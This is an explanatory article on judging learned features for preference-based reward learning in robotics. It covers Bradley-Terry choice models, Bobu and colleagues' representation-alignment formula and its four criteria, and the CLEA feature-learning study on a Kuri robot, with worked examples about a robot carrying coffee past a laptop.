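# How to judge learned features used to find out what people prefer

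## Learning preferences from comparisons, and why it needs features

Preference learning methods infer what a person wants from the choices they make. The person compares two things a system might do, picks the better one, and repeats this tens of times. A program then estimates a rule that would explain the choices and uses it to score options the person never saw. Roboticists use these methods to adapt a robot's movements to its owner, and language model developers use them to train models on people's choices between two answers.

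The program usually works on features, which are numbers that describe each option, rather than on the raw movement or text. It can learn only the preferences that these features can express. Often another program has learned the features from data, and then it is not obvious whether they capture what people care about. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a good set of features should achieve, and *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) measures this in terms of completeness, simplicity, minimality and explainability.

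Comparisons are popular because they are easier for people than the alternatives. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) notes that people cannot reliably assign a number to a single robot movement. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues point out in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that demonstrating a good movement by hand is also hard when the robot has many joints. But each comparison gives very little information, one bit according to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), so the learner needs a description of behaviour that leaves few unknowns to estimate.

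### A robot, a mug and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a desk to its owner, who cares how fast the mug travels, how far it tilts and how close it passes to a laptop.

A *behaviour* is something a system might do or produce that a person can compare with an alternative. In the mug example, it is one whole movement of the arm, from pick-up to handover. In the experiments of Dennler and colleagues, it is a video on a robot's screen, a sound, or a head movement. They assume that every behaviour on offer gets the job done, so a choice between two of them reflects the person's taste, not whether the behaviour succeeds. The same assumption applies to the mug example.

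A raw recording of the movement is long. For an arm of this kind, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) used 27 numbers for each instant to give the positions of the joints and of the objects in the scene, plus a rotation matrix for the orientation of the robot's hand. A *feature set* replaces the recording with a short list of numbers, and its *dimension* is the length of that list. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) gives formulas for two of the features the owner needs. The tilt feature is 0 for an upright cup and rises as the cup tips. The laptop feature is 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance between hand and laptop, with a minimum of zero, so it is highest directly over the laptop and is zero at 0.3 metres or more.

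Features only describe. A *reward function* adds the opinion: it gives each behaviour a score, higher for behaviour the person likes better. The usual choice in this field is a *linear reward*, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + w₃φ₃(ξ)

Here ξ is the behaviour, the φs are its features and the ws are the weights. Learning the owner's preferences then comes down to finding three numbers. Suppose that every feature runs from 0 to 1 and that the owner's weights are +2 for speed, −4 for tilt and −3 for closeness to the laptop. Two ways across the desk might then compare like this:

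| Behaviour | Speed | Tilt | Closeness to laptop | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: direct, passing close to the laptop | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| B: slower, going round the laptop | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* calls it very limiting to assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, and replaces the sum with a Gaussian process, which can fit curved relationships. But the features themselves can supply some of the curvature. For example, the owner stops caring about the mug's distance from the laptop past 30 centimetres, and the laptop feature already levels off at that distance. How well a linear reward can fit someone's preferences therefore depends a good deal on who or what wrote the features.

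### From a choice to a probability

People do not choose with perfect consistency, so the learner needs a model of choice that leaves room for error. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring B to A depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(B over A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(B) − R(A)))

For the two routes above, the difference is 0.3 − (−0.7) = 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37, the owner picks the detour with probability 1/1.37, or about 73% of the time. The probability is 50% for a difference of 0, 88% for 2, and 95% for 3.

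Adding ten to every reward changes none of these predictions, but multiplying every weight by ten turns a difference of 1 into a difference of 10 and makes the owner's choices almost perfectly predictable. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how decisive the person is, and their ratios reflect how much of one feature the person will trade for another.

With a linear reward, the features also enter as differences. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of teaching slides, describes learning from comparisons as logistic regression on the differences between two options' features. Tilt is 0.1 for both routes, so it cancels, and the owner's answer doesn't affect the tilt weight. If two behaviours match on every feature, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred whatever the weights are, even if the owner finds one delightful and the other alarming.

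The model also assumes that the person weighs every feature at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) doubt this in *Asking Smarter Questions*, because working memory is limited and people attend to some aspects of a task at the expense of others. They add a multiplier to the model for each feature in each question, which is zero if the person ignored that feature when answering.

### One round of questions

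The learner starts with many candidate sets of weights, all about equally plausible. It shows the owner behaviours A and B, and the owner picks B. The learner then raises the probability of the candidates that made this answer likely. The owner's true weights gave B a 73% chance of being picked. A rival candidate with the same weights for speed and tilt but zero for the laptop gave B only 31%, because B is just the slower option if the laptop doesn't count. The answer therefore shifts the odds between the two by a factor of about 2.4 in favour of the true weights. It then picks a new pair of behaviours and repeats the process.

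Much of the research concerns that last step. *APReL* (2021), a software library for these methods, credits Sadigh and colleagues with an early rule, volume removal, which picks the pair whose answer should eliminate the most candidate weights. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, under this rule, showing the person two identical behaviours counts as an optimal question. Even when the behaviours differ, the rule tends to pick pairs that nobody can tell apart. For example, if the robot's speed could lie anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, the rule would have the owner choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

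Their replacement, information gain, is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would feel in giving it. A pair scores high when the learner cannot predict the choice but the person can make it easily. For the mug, that might be two movements with equal speed and tilt, one straight over the laptop and one well clear of it. They also derive a rule that the learner should stop asking once the best remaining question is worth less than the trouble of answering it.

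The learner can take its first estimate of a person's preferences from demonstrations, but these are good evidence only about the features the demonstrator attended to. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) identifies neglected features by how widely they vary from one demonstration to the next, since features that people took care over vary little. Merker and colleagues keep the estimates for features that vary little and discard the rest, which steers the early questions towards preferences the demonstrations left unclear. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when questions were few.

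People have time to answer only a limited number of questions. Stanford's slides describe a driving simulator in which the learned behaviour was erratic at first, followed the lane after 30 questions and avoided collisions after 70. In the first study by Dennler and colleagues, participants took an average of 27 seconds to choose among three options. At that pace, 70 questions would take about half an hour. Each extra feature adds a weight to learn, which requires some answers that bear on it.

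### Where the features come from

An engineer can write the features, as with tilt and closeness to the laptop. Such features are meaningful to people and make learning quick. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a procedure for people without this expertise: they state the task's objectives, derive measurable outcomes from them, keep a subset that causally represents the rest, and fit linear weights to that subset using comparisons. But Bobu and colleagues, in their 2020 work on feature learning, consider it impossible in real tasks to specify beforehand everything that end users might care about. For example, an owner might care about a stack of signed contracts instead of the laptop.

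A program can instead learn features from recordings of behaviour alone. An *autoencoder* is a neural network trained to compress each recording into a short list of numbers and rebuild the recording from that list. After training, the lists serve as the features. A *variational autoencoder* is also trained to bring the lists, taken over all the recordings, closer to a standard bell-shaped distribution. This discourages large gaps, so nearby lists tend to represent similar behaviours.

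Neither network receives any information about what people care about. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) identifies this as the difficulty of learning from unlabelled movements, since no explicit signal marks what to preserve. Dennler and colleagues give the example of two robot gestures, one of fear and one of excitement, that can involve very similar joint positions. A network that only has to rebuild joint positions places them close together, though no human observer would. With the mug, a wide swing of the elbow changes many of the recorded numbers, while a few centimetres of clearance from the laptop changes hardly any, so an autoencoder will probably use its short list to describe the elbow's movement.

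Large networks already trained by other developers provide features with almost no extra work. Dennler and colleagues took features for videos and head movements from X-CLIP, a model of video and language, and features for sounds from the audio model AST. According to Stanford's slides, pretrained networks achieve two to three times the success rate with five to ten times fewer demonstrations. That result is encouraging for learning tasks, but it is weak evidence about how one owner likes coffee carried.

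The remaining source of features is people. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, trained a network on ordinary pairwise choices in a driving scenario to supply one feature beyond the hand-written ones. Prediction improved, and the results differed from user to user. Bobu and colleagues (2020) ask for more specific input, called a feature trace. The owner places the robot's hand over the laptop and draws it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature's value should fall all along that path, so every pair of points on it gives a comparison, and a trace of 21 points yields 210 comparisons. They collected 20 traces for a simple feature and 40 for a complicated one.

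Giving instructions in words takes people even less effort. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and a language model adds a laptop feature, widens it to cover all electronics and drops an irrelevant feature about a bowl. Dennler and colleagues use the choices people make during ordinary use about which behaviours to try out and which to pass over. In their 2024 survey, Bobu and colleagues see a trade-off across all these methods, in which more human supervision tends to bring the features closer to the ones people use but takes people more effort.

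### When the laptop is missing

The *human representation* is the set of aspects by which a person actually judges a behaviour. We stipulated that the mug's owner judges by speed, tilt and closeness to the laptop, but nobody can look up a real owner's representation.

Suppose an engineer supplied speed and tilt as features but didn't think of the laptop. The same owner still picks B over A 73% of the time. The learner has a speed of 0.9 and a tilt of 0.1 for A, and a speed of 0.5 and a tilt of 0.1 for B. Tilt is the same for both, so only speed can account for the preference, and because B is slower, the owner appears to dislike speed. A speed weight of −2.5 reproduces the 73% exactly, since −2.5 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 1, but the true weight is +2.

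The learned rule is wrong even though it fits the sample perfectly. If the laptop is removed from the desk and the same two speeds are offered, the owner chooses the faster movement 69% of the time, but the learner predicts 27%. With the laptop back on the desk, the robot will move slowly, quite possibly straight over the keyboard, because nothing in its reward penalizes that route. If the detours in the sample had also been the steadier movements, the learner would have attributed some of the owner's preference to tilt.

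Asking more questions only partly fixes this. As long as most of the slow movements on offer also go round the laptop, further answers reinforce the mistake. If the questions break that link, the answers start to contradict each other, the weights shrink towards zero, and the owner seems inconsistent. For example, when two movements have equal speed and tilt but score 0.7 and 0.1 on closeness, the owner picks the safer one 86% of the time. No weights on speed and tilt can predict that choice better than a coin toss.

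Extra features cause a related problem. Merker and colleagues put an apple, among other distractors, into their own simulated coffee scene. If the apple happens to lie beside the laptop, distance from the apple explains the owner's choices as well as distance from the laptop does, but only while the apple stays there.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports such errors on a real robot arm, though with pushes and demonstrations rather than comparisons. In one case, the arm's reward included distance from the table but not the angle of the cup. When a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, the usual method changed the weight on distance from the table, and the arm began to oscillate. In another case, twelve people guided the arm to keep coffee away from their bodies,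 but the arm had no feature for that. Some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. The analysis inferred from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person wanted to avoid the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues address this by estimating both the weights and how well any set of weights could explain what the person does. When the fit is poor, their method learns little from that behavior. In a study with twelve participants, this reduced the error when people corrected something outside the feature set and made no significant difference when they corrected something inside it. The method is least effective when a known feature changes together with the missing one, as the laptop feature did with the body feature. Bobu and colleagues expect this weakness to grow with more expressive models, because a richer model can explain almost any single input, and it would take much more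 input from the person to expose the problem.

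## The four criteria and the formula behind them

The robot that never learned about the laptop had a feature set with a hole in it. In their 2024 survey of more than 100 robotics papers, Bobu and colleagues describe failures like this as a mismatch between the human representation and the robot's. They ask four things of the robot's representation:

- It should capture everything relevant to the task. A cleaning robot whose only feature is the amount of dust it collects fails here, because it does best by dumping the dust and sweeping it up again.
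- It should leave out what is irrelevant. Otherwise the learner may rely on something like the apple that happens to lie beside the laptop.
- It should take people little time and effort to teach. With unlimited patience, an owner could demonstrate the task in every possible kitchen and office, but no owner has that.
- It should allow explanation, so that people can find out what the robot has learned, preferably before it acts on it.

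### Alignment as a number

Bobu and colleagues then combine these wishes into one score. In any situation the robot has its sensor readings, such as joint angles and camera images, and the person has what they see and hear. Write φ_R for the features that the robot computes from its readings, and φ_H for the human representation of the same situation. The alignment between the two is

alignment = − min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

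The sum runs over all the situations the robot and the person could face. F is a fixed matrix of weights that turns the robot's features into a guess at each of the person's features. The formula squares the errors of these guesses, adds them up, and uses the F that makes the total smallest. It then subtracts a penalty, λ, for every number in the robot's feature set. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

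The squared error reflects the criterion that the robot's features should capture everything relevant. If no F can rebuild the person's features from the robot's, the robot may be missing something. The penalty λ reflects the criterion that irrelevant features should be left out, since every extra feature adds the same penalty whether it helps or not. The formula reflects the criterion of sparing people effort only by requiring F to be linear, and it has no term for explanation.

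The error measures how well the person's features can be recovered from the robot's, but not the reverse. If the robot also tracks its battery temperature, the error doesn't increase, and the extra number only adds a penalty of λ.

### Why the map is linear

Suppose the robot could ask its owner to label situations with the values of φ_H and then learn a translation from its own features to the owner's. A neural network could learn almost any translation, but it might need very many labels before it worked in every situation, and each label takes the owner's time. So "easy to recover" should mean that a simple translation is enough.

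Learning theory has formal measures of simplicity, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and Rademacher complexity, which describe how easily a family of functions can fit arbitrary data. Bobu and colleagues mention these measures but use linear maps instead, citing experiments in which linear maps were a good proxy. A linear map from ten robot features to three human ones has only 30 weights to estimate.

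Computer vision offers some evidence that a linear map can bring a model's features much closer to people's judgments. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews work in which most vision models agreed poorly with people about which pictures are similar, until researchers fitted a linear transformation to the models' features. The features apparently contained much of the right information, but in the wrong coordinates. This is only mild support, because judging which pictures look alike is a different task from judging how a robot should carry coffee.

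Linearity also has a consequence for preference learning. If the owner's reward is a weighted sum of their own features, R = w·φ_H, and a linear map recovers those features exactly, φ_H = Fᵀφ_R, then

R = w·Fᵀφ_R = (Fw)·φ_R

The reward is then also a weighted sum of the robot's features, with weights Fw. This holds for any w, so a feature set with zero error can express every linear reward on the human features, including that of a second owner who weights the same features differently.

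### Why explainability has no term

Bobu and colleagues argue that explanation takes almost no extra work once recovery is easy. A robot with a good estimate of the translation can show its owner examples of behaviour labelled with translated values instead of its internal numbers. The owner might see a video of the arm labelled "tilt 0.1, closeness to laptop 0.7" and object that the arm was nowhere near the laptop.

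"Almost" refers to two difficulties. The robot needs labels from the person to estimate the translation, and the formula was supposed to spare the person that effort. A label also helps only if the person can understand it, so a feature set could score very well on the formula and still mean nothing to them. Bobu and colleagues therefore call for further tools that turn the translation into language or pictures.

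### Four feature sets compared

A small example shows how the score behaves. Suppose that the owner judges the mug by two features, each either 0 or 1: whether it stays upright, and whether it stays clear of the laptop. There are four possible states, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Now take four candidate feature sets for the robot:

- A contains only the upright feature.
- B contains two numbers, the sum of the owner's features and their difference.
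- C contains the two numbers of B and eight irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the mug.
- D contains a single number, 2 × upright + clear, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3 depending on the state.

For A, the map recovers the upright feature exactly, but its estimate of the clearance feature can only be a multiple of the upright feature. When upright is 0, the estimate has to be 0, which is off by 1 in one of the two states. When upright is 1, the best estimate is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in both states. The squared errors add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5.

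For B, half the sum plus half the difference gives the upright feature, and half the sum minus half the difference gives clearance, so the error is 0. The same map works for C, with zero weight on the eight irrelevant numbers. For D, the best multipliers are 5/14 for the upright feature and 4/14 for clearance. These leave errors of 3/14 and 12/14, which add up to about 1.07.

| Feature set | Dimension | Error, best linear map | Error, best map of any kind | Score at λ = 0.1 |
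|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: upright only | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| B: sum and difference | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| C: B plus eight irrelevant | 10 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| D: 2 × upright + clear | 1 | 1.07 | 0 | −1.17 |

A and D both do badly, but for different reasons. A has no information about the laptop, so even the best guess, 0.5 every time, leaves an error of 1.0. Each of D's four values belongs to exactly one state, so a lookup table would recover both features perfectly. Bobu and colleagues list the error with any map and the error with a linear map separately when they compare types of representation, but the formula includes only the linear one. An engineer who saw only the final scores couldn't tell that A needs a new feature, while D only needs a better encoding of the information it already has.

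Part of the gap between A and D arises because F multiplies features but cannot add a constant. With a constant allowed, both errors fall to exactly 1.0 and the two sets tie, while B and C don't change. Subtracting each feature's average beforehand has the same effect and seems a sensible precaution when computing the score.

A fifth candidate is more worrying. It uses only eight random numbers attached to each of the four states. A linear map can produce any values when each state has at least as many unrelated numbers as there are states, so the error is 0 and the score is −0.8, second only to B's. Random numbers would soon fail if the formula were summed over all situations, as written, but anyone who computes it has to use a sample. The penalty on dimension gives some protection against such accidental fits, but testing the map on situations that weren't used to choose it gives more.

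### How much a dimension should cost

At λ = 0.1, C narrowly beats D, but at 0.12 D overtakes C. Above 0.17, A also beats C, so a set that ignores the laptop outranks one that contains everything the owner cares about. Above about 1.07, D also beats B, because the advantage of having only one dimension outweighs D's errors.

Bobu and colleagues leave λ to the designer and give no rule for choosing it. When they rescored two earlier experiments with the formula, they used 0.0001, so 10,000 extra features would lower the score as much as one unit of squared error. With that value, B would score −0.0002 and C −0.001, and the eight irrelevant features would hardly matter. The published scores therefore measure almost nothing but recovery, and reflect very little of whether a feature set is free of clutter.

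A value of λ that suits one study also may not suit another. If the person's features include a distance and the experimenter switches from metres to centimetres, that feature's squared errors grow by a factor of 10,000 while the dimension stays the same. Adding more situations to the sum also increases the error. Rescaling every human feature to the same spread and averaging over situations would remove both problems, but the experimenter would still have to decide how much recovery must improve to justify an extra dimension.

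*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) instead reports the quantities separately, for features learned from images with known underlying factors. *Informativeness* measures how well the best of the trained translators recovers the factors. *Explicitness* measures how early recovery becomes this good as the translators go from simple to complex, and is 1 when the simplest does as well as any. *Size* is the number of factors divided by the number of features.

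On a set of images with seven factors, they trained autoencoders of different sizes:

| Features in the autoencoder | Informativeness | Explicitness | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Ten features recover nearly all the information, and using 500 instead makes it considerably easier to extract. A single score with a fixed λ would hide this tradeoff between the number of features and ease of extraction. Whether the extra features are worthwhile depends on how many questions people are willing to answer.

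### The main objection to the formula

The formula requires φ_H, which is unavailable for a real owner. Bobu and colleagues could rescore the earlier experiments only because the experimenters had chosen the true features in advance, one to three in one experiment and four in the other.

According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, cognitive scientists typically treat people as black boxes and infer their mental representations from behaviour. For example, they ask people how similar various items are and then use multidimensional scaling, which places the items on a map so that similar ones lie close together. The map shows which items a person groups together, but researchers have to interpret why.

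Asking people directly also falls short. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010) reports that people facing real decisions list their own objectives poorly, both because they don't consider a wide enough range and because they don't think hard enough to state every objective within the range they do consider. The mug's owner might well say "don't spill it" and not think of the laptop until the arm swings over the keyboard.

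Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve their formula. They defend it as a standard for judging future methods by how closely each approximates a solution to the full problem. They also hope it will let roboticists borrow from other fields. For instance, the dimension term connects the goal of leaving out irrelevant information to research on compression, including information bottleneck methods, which look for the shortest description that keeps the information needed for a given purpose.

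This defence is fair but limited. The formula lets researchers say exactly what a practical test leaves out, and simulated people with known features can at least expose a bad method. But an engineer cannot use the formula to find out which of two feature sets suits a real user of the robot.

### From recovering features to predicting choices

Dennler and colleagues adopted the four criteria, gave them short names and found something to measure for each. The measurements use people's rankings of robot behaviours, so they don't require access to φ_H.

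| What Bobu and colleagues ask for | Its place in the formula | Name in Dennler and colleagues | What Dennler and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture everything relevant | Squared error | Completeness | How often a neural network reward, trained on the features, predicts a person's unseen choices |
| Take little human effort | F must be linear | Simplicity | How closely and quickly a linear reward approaches the person's preferences, for feature sets of 8 to 128 dimensions |
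| Leave out the irrelevant | λ × dimension | Minimality | The same, for the 8-dimensional feature sets only |
| Allow explanation | None | Explainability | How similar a person's favourite behaviour is to the nearest one that earlier users had designed |

The change to completeness matters most. Bobu and colleagues want to recover each of the person's features, while Dennler and colleagues want to predict the person's choices. Feature set D shows how much these goals can differ. For an owner whose weights are 2 for upright and 1 for clear, D is identical to the owner's reward, so it predicts every choice, even though it scored −1.17 on alignment.

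A second owner has weights of 1 and −1, perhaps because they like the mug upright and within reach, next to the laptop. The four states form six pairs, and this owner has a preference in five. A linear reward on D can get at most three of the five right, because it can only rank the states from 0 to 3 or from 3 to 0. A neural network can get all five right, because D has a different value for each state. With enough answers to train on, D would pass a test of completeness for both owners but fail a test of simplicity for the second.

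This change helps because choices can be observed. However, a good result applies only to the people who answered and the behaviours they saw. For example, if no participant is like the second owner, the results will show no fault in a linear reward on D.

Bobu and colleagues' wording concerns the effort of teaching the robot its *features*, but the formula already replaces this with a linear F. Dennler and colleagues' definition of simplicity keeps the linearity and applies it to the reward. Their measure reflects how many questions it takes to learn someone's preferences once the features exist, but not the work that went into the features. A set that took each user an hour of labelling can therefore receive the same mark as one that took users no time. Dennler and colleagues clearly care about that work, since they designed CLEA, their method for learning features from what people choose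 to try out, to avoid it, but none of their four measurements would detect it.

In the formula, low dimension also stands for leaving out irrelevant information. Dimension counts the numbers in a set regardless of what they describe, so a set with the upright feature and the distance from an apple has two dimensions, just like B.

Explainability changed in a different way. Bobu and colleagues imagine the robot translating its features into the person's terms. Dennler and colleagues measure whether a familiar example is close to the behaviour in question. The robot could show the person that example without translating anything.

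### Another meaning of completeness

The word "completeness" has a different technical sense in research on disentangled representations, which aims to give each underlying factor in the data its own feature. Eastwood and Williams introduced that sense in 2018. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) defines it as the degree to which a single feature captures each factor, and *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) still uses the word this way. Dennler and colleagues use "completeness" to mean something closer to what disentanglement researchers call informativeness.

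The two senses can lead to opposite conclusions. Eastwood and colleagues restate the 2018 measure using the share each feature contributes to predicting a given factor. The completeness for that factor is 1 minus the entropy of these shares, with the number of features as the base of the logarithm. It is 1 if only one feature contributes and 0 if all features contribute equally.

In feature set B, the sum and the difference contribute equally to both of the owner's features. The shares are 0.5 and 0.5, so their entropy is 1 and B's completeness is 0, the worst possible score, even though B recovers everything. In C, eight of the ten features contribute nothing. The entropy to base 10 is 0.30, so C's completeness is 0.70. Adding eight irrelevant features therefore raises the score. A reader who finds a high "completeness" in a paper on learned features should check which of the two quantities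 it is.

### The same problem in decision analysis

Decision analysts chose features long before roboticists did. They help people such as hospital managers or airport planners compare options that differ in several respects, which they call attributes. Raiffa (1969), in *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, described a hierarchical procedure for listing relevant attributes, with examples from transport planning and medical treatment. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) says that attributes should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Understandability is close to explainability. But these criteria describe individual attributes, whereas minimality is a property of a whole set, since a feature can be excellent on its own and still repeat what another covers.

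In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) looks for a rule for scoring options that takes as few questions as possible to determine, and he considers when a weighted sum is enough. One condition is that the trade-off between any two attributes must not depend on the levels of the others. For the mug, the owner should be willing to give up the same amount of speed for a steadier cup wherever the laptop is. That is doubtful, because a tilting mug is much worse over a keyboard than over bare wood. If the condition fails, no weighted sum of separate scores for speed, tilt and closeness can represent the owner's preferences exactly. An engineer could fix this by adding a feature, tilt multiplied by closeness, which makes the reward linear again but adds a dimension.

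Keeney also describes an early test that resembles the one for completeness. Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots about the safety of landing under different combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel, and built a scoring function for each pilot. They then asked each pilot which situation was preferable in each of forty pairs, and compared the answers with the function's predictions. Yntema and Klem judged the results satisfactory.

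Everyone involved with the pilots knew what "visibility" meant, so if the function had mispredicted a pilot's choice, the analysts could have asked what they had left out. With learned features, such as 128 numbers from a neural network, neither the engineer nor the user knows which question to ask.

### When several people share a feature set

People differ in what they care about and how much they care about it, and a manufacturer would like one feature set to serve many owners. Bobu and colleagues suggest three ways to extend the formula. The robot can align its features with the union of everyone's representations, which includes anything that matters to anyone. It can align with each person separately. Or it can start from the union and then specialize to each person.

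Judging features against the union puts completeness for the group in conflict with minimality for its members. Suppose one owner cares only whether the mug is upright and another only whether it is clear of the laptop. The union contains both features, and at λ = 0.1 feature set B scores −0.2 against it. For the first owner alone, B still scores −0.2, but A now recovers everything that matters and scores −0.1. If a hundred owners each care about a different feature, a set that covers the union needs a hundred features and scores −10 for each owner, while a set containing only that owner's feature scores −0.1.

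Dennler and colleagues in effect use a shared set of features. They trained the features on the explorations of 25 people, then kept them fixed while learning a separate reward for each of 42 other people. Many of the behaviours a person tried out had little to do with that person's own taste, but Dennler and colleagues found that they still contained information about what other users liked. A new user's reward can give zero weight to a feature that mattered only to somebody else, but the learner has to discover this from the user's answers.

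## Setting up a fair comparison

Before computing any score, an engineer comparing feature sets must decide whose preferences count, who supplies the data, what to test the features against, and how large a difference has to be to be meaningful. A bad decision here can make a useless feature set look good. The CLEA study by Dennler and colleagues is a helpful example because it handles most of these decisions well and its weak points are common ones.

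### Twenty-five people and a Kuri robot

Dennler and colleagues gave Kuri, a small home robot, a screen and a backpack so that it could fetch things. It needed four signals to show when it was idle, when it was searching, when it had an item in its backpack, and when it had information about an item. Twenty-five people designed these signals, choosing from 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements.

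The sessions took place in a conference room with a kitchen, to resemble a home. Participants designed the four signals in random order and took as long as they liked. Then they used Kuri while solving a word search. The puzzle contained ten words but listed only seven. The other three were on labels attached to a stapler, a salt shaker and a doorstop, which Kuri had to find. The stapler didn't fit in the backpack, so Kuri had to signal the person to come over. Participants knew about this task before they started designing, so they had a reason to want signals they would notice and understand.

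While designing signals, participants could try out any behaviour on the robot. Dennler and colleagues call each trial an *exploratory action*. The program also asked participants to choose among three options. On average, a participant made 72.72 exploratory actions, at about 9 seconds each, and answered 15.32 questions, at 27 seconds each. The whole group made 1,818 exploratory actions and gave 383 answers. The exploratory actions also required no extra work from participants, since people have to try things out anyway to design a signal.

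### How CLEA turns trials into features

For each participant, CLEA divides the behaviours that the person saw into those they tried and those they passed over. It then draws two behaviours from one group and one from the other. Half the time the two come from the tried group, and half the time from the passed-over group. Call the two a and p, and the odd one out n. The network that computes the features φ then adjusts itself to reduce this *triplet loss*:

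L = max(‖φ(a) − φ(p)‖² − ‖φ(a) − φ(n)‖² + α, 0) + max(‖φ(p) − φ(a)‖² − ‖φ(p) − φ(n)‖² + α, 0)

The first part is zero once the squared distance from a to n exceeds the squared distance from a to p by at least α. The second part is the same, with a and p swapped.

For example, suppose the network describes each video with two numbers and α = 0.1, the value Dennler and colleagues used for videos and sounds. A person tried two videos, which the network places at (0, 0) and (0.3, 0), and passed over a third, at (0.2, 0.2). The squared distance between the tried videos is 0.09. The third video is at squared distances of 0.08 and 0.05 from them, so the loss is 0.11 + 0.14 = 0.25. If the network moves the third video to (0.2, 0.6), these distances grow to 0.40 and 0.37 and the loss falls to zero.

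This is useful if the behaviours people try share something they care about. A person who wants Kuri to look as if it is searching might try a map, a magnifying glass and a radar sweep, and skip a video of a cat. CLEA is trained to place the three videos together, which an autoencoder is unlikely to do because they have few pixels in common.

The loss doesn't depend on whether the person liked what they tried, so a disappointing trial counts as much as the one that ended the search. Dennler and colleagues tested a version that gave more weight to later trials, when people were presumably closer to what they wanted, and found no clear benefit.

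The passed-over group is the more doubtful of the method's two groups. People may skip one sound because it is shrill and another because it is gloomy, but the loss still pulls the two together. They may also skip a behaviour because it was at the bottom of the screen. With many participants, some of these errors should cancel out, because different people skip different things.

CLEA also needs more data than you might expect from the number of triplets. If someone tries 10 behaviours and passes over 90, those choices give 44,100 possible triplets, but they all come from the same 10 trials. Dennler and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the twelve combinations of signal and kind of behaviour, with an average of about 150 trials per network.

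Two variants add the training goal of an older method to the triplet loss. CLEA+AE uses an autoencoder's goal, and CLEA+VAE uses a variational autoencoder's.

### Whose preferences count

An engineer first has to decide which people the features are for, and which tasks those people will be doing. Bobu and colleagues note that when a robot has several tasks, the human representation reflects what matters across all of them. The engineer therefore has to choose whether to test the features on one task or on the whole range. Dennler and colleagues trained separate networks for each signal, treating the four signals as four tasks, so their results provide little evidence about whether one set of features could serve all four.

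Dennler and colleagues recruited both groups from students at one university. The 25 designers were 19 to 43 years old, with a median of 25. The 42 people in the second study were 18 to 32, with a median of 24. They rated their familiarity with robots at a median of 3 out of 9, which is good for a study of ordinary users. But a home robot will also have users in their seventies, who may not hear a high-pitched chirp or may find a flashing screen unpleasant. If none of the designers avoided high-pitched sounds, their data would not have led CLEA to learn a feature for pitch. The test wouldn't reveal that gap if the people in the second study didn't mind those sounds either.

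Larger samples from the same university would not fix this. It would be better to recruit the testers from the people who will use the robot, even if the designers are students. The size of any drop in the scores would then show how well the features carry over to those users.

The skill of the people who supply the training data also matters. When Bobu and colleagues rescored an earlier experiment, features that experts had taught on a real robot arm were clearly better aligned than the raw recordings. The advantage shrank when the features were taught in a simulator or by novices. A comparison that uses features the researchers taught themselves will therefore probably overstate what a customer would get.

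### Keeping designers and testers apart

In the second study, 42 new people each ranked five behaviours from best to worst, ten times. Using new people matters because features can reflect the tastes of those who supplied the training data. Suppose a designer tried every video with a cat in it, and CLEA learned a cat feature as a result. That feature would predict the same designer's rankings very well, but this wouldn't show that it helps with anyone else. It can only help predict new people's rankings if some of them also care about cats.

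Settings that the engineer chooses by hand should get the same care. Dennler and colleagues tried seven values of α, from 0.01 to 10, and chose among them using the 383 answers from the first study, not the testers' rankings. If they had used the rankings, the chosen α would have suited those particular rankings, and the test scores would have been too high.

### Real people or simulated ones

A feature set also needs a reference to be judged against, and a *simulated person* can provide one. This is a program with known features and weights that answers questions according to a choice model such as Bradley-Terry. The engineer can ask it thousands of questions and check whether the learner found the right weights. The engineer can also plant faults, for example by giving the simulated owner of the mug a dislike of passing near laptops, withholding the laptop feature from the robot, and checking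 whether the test detects the omission.

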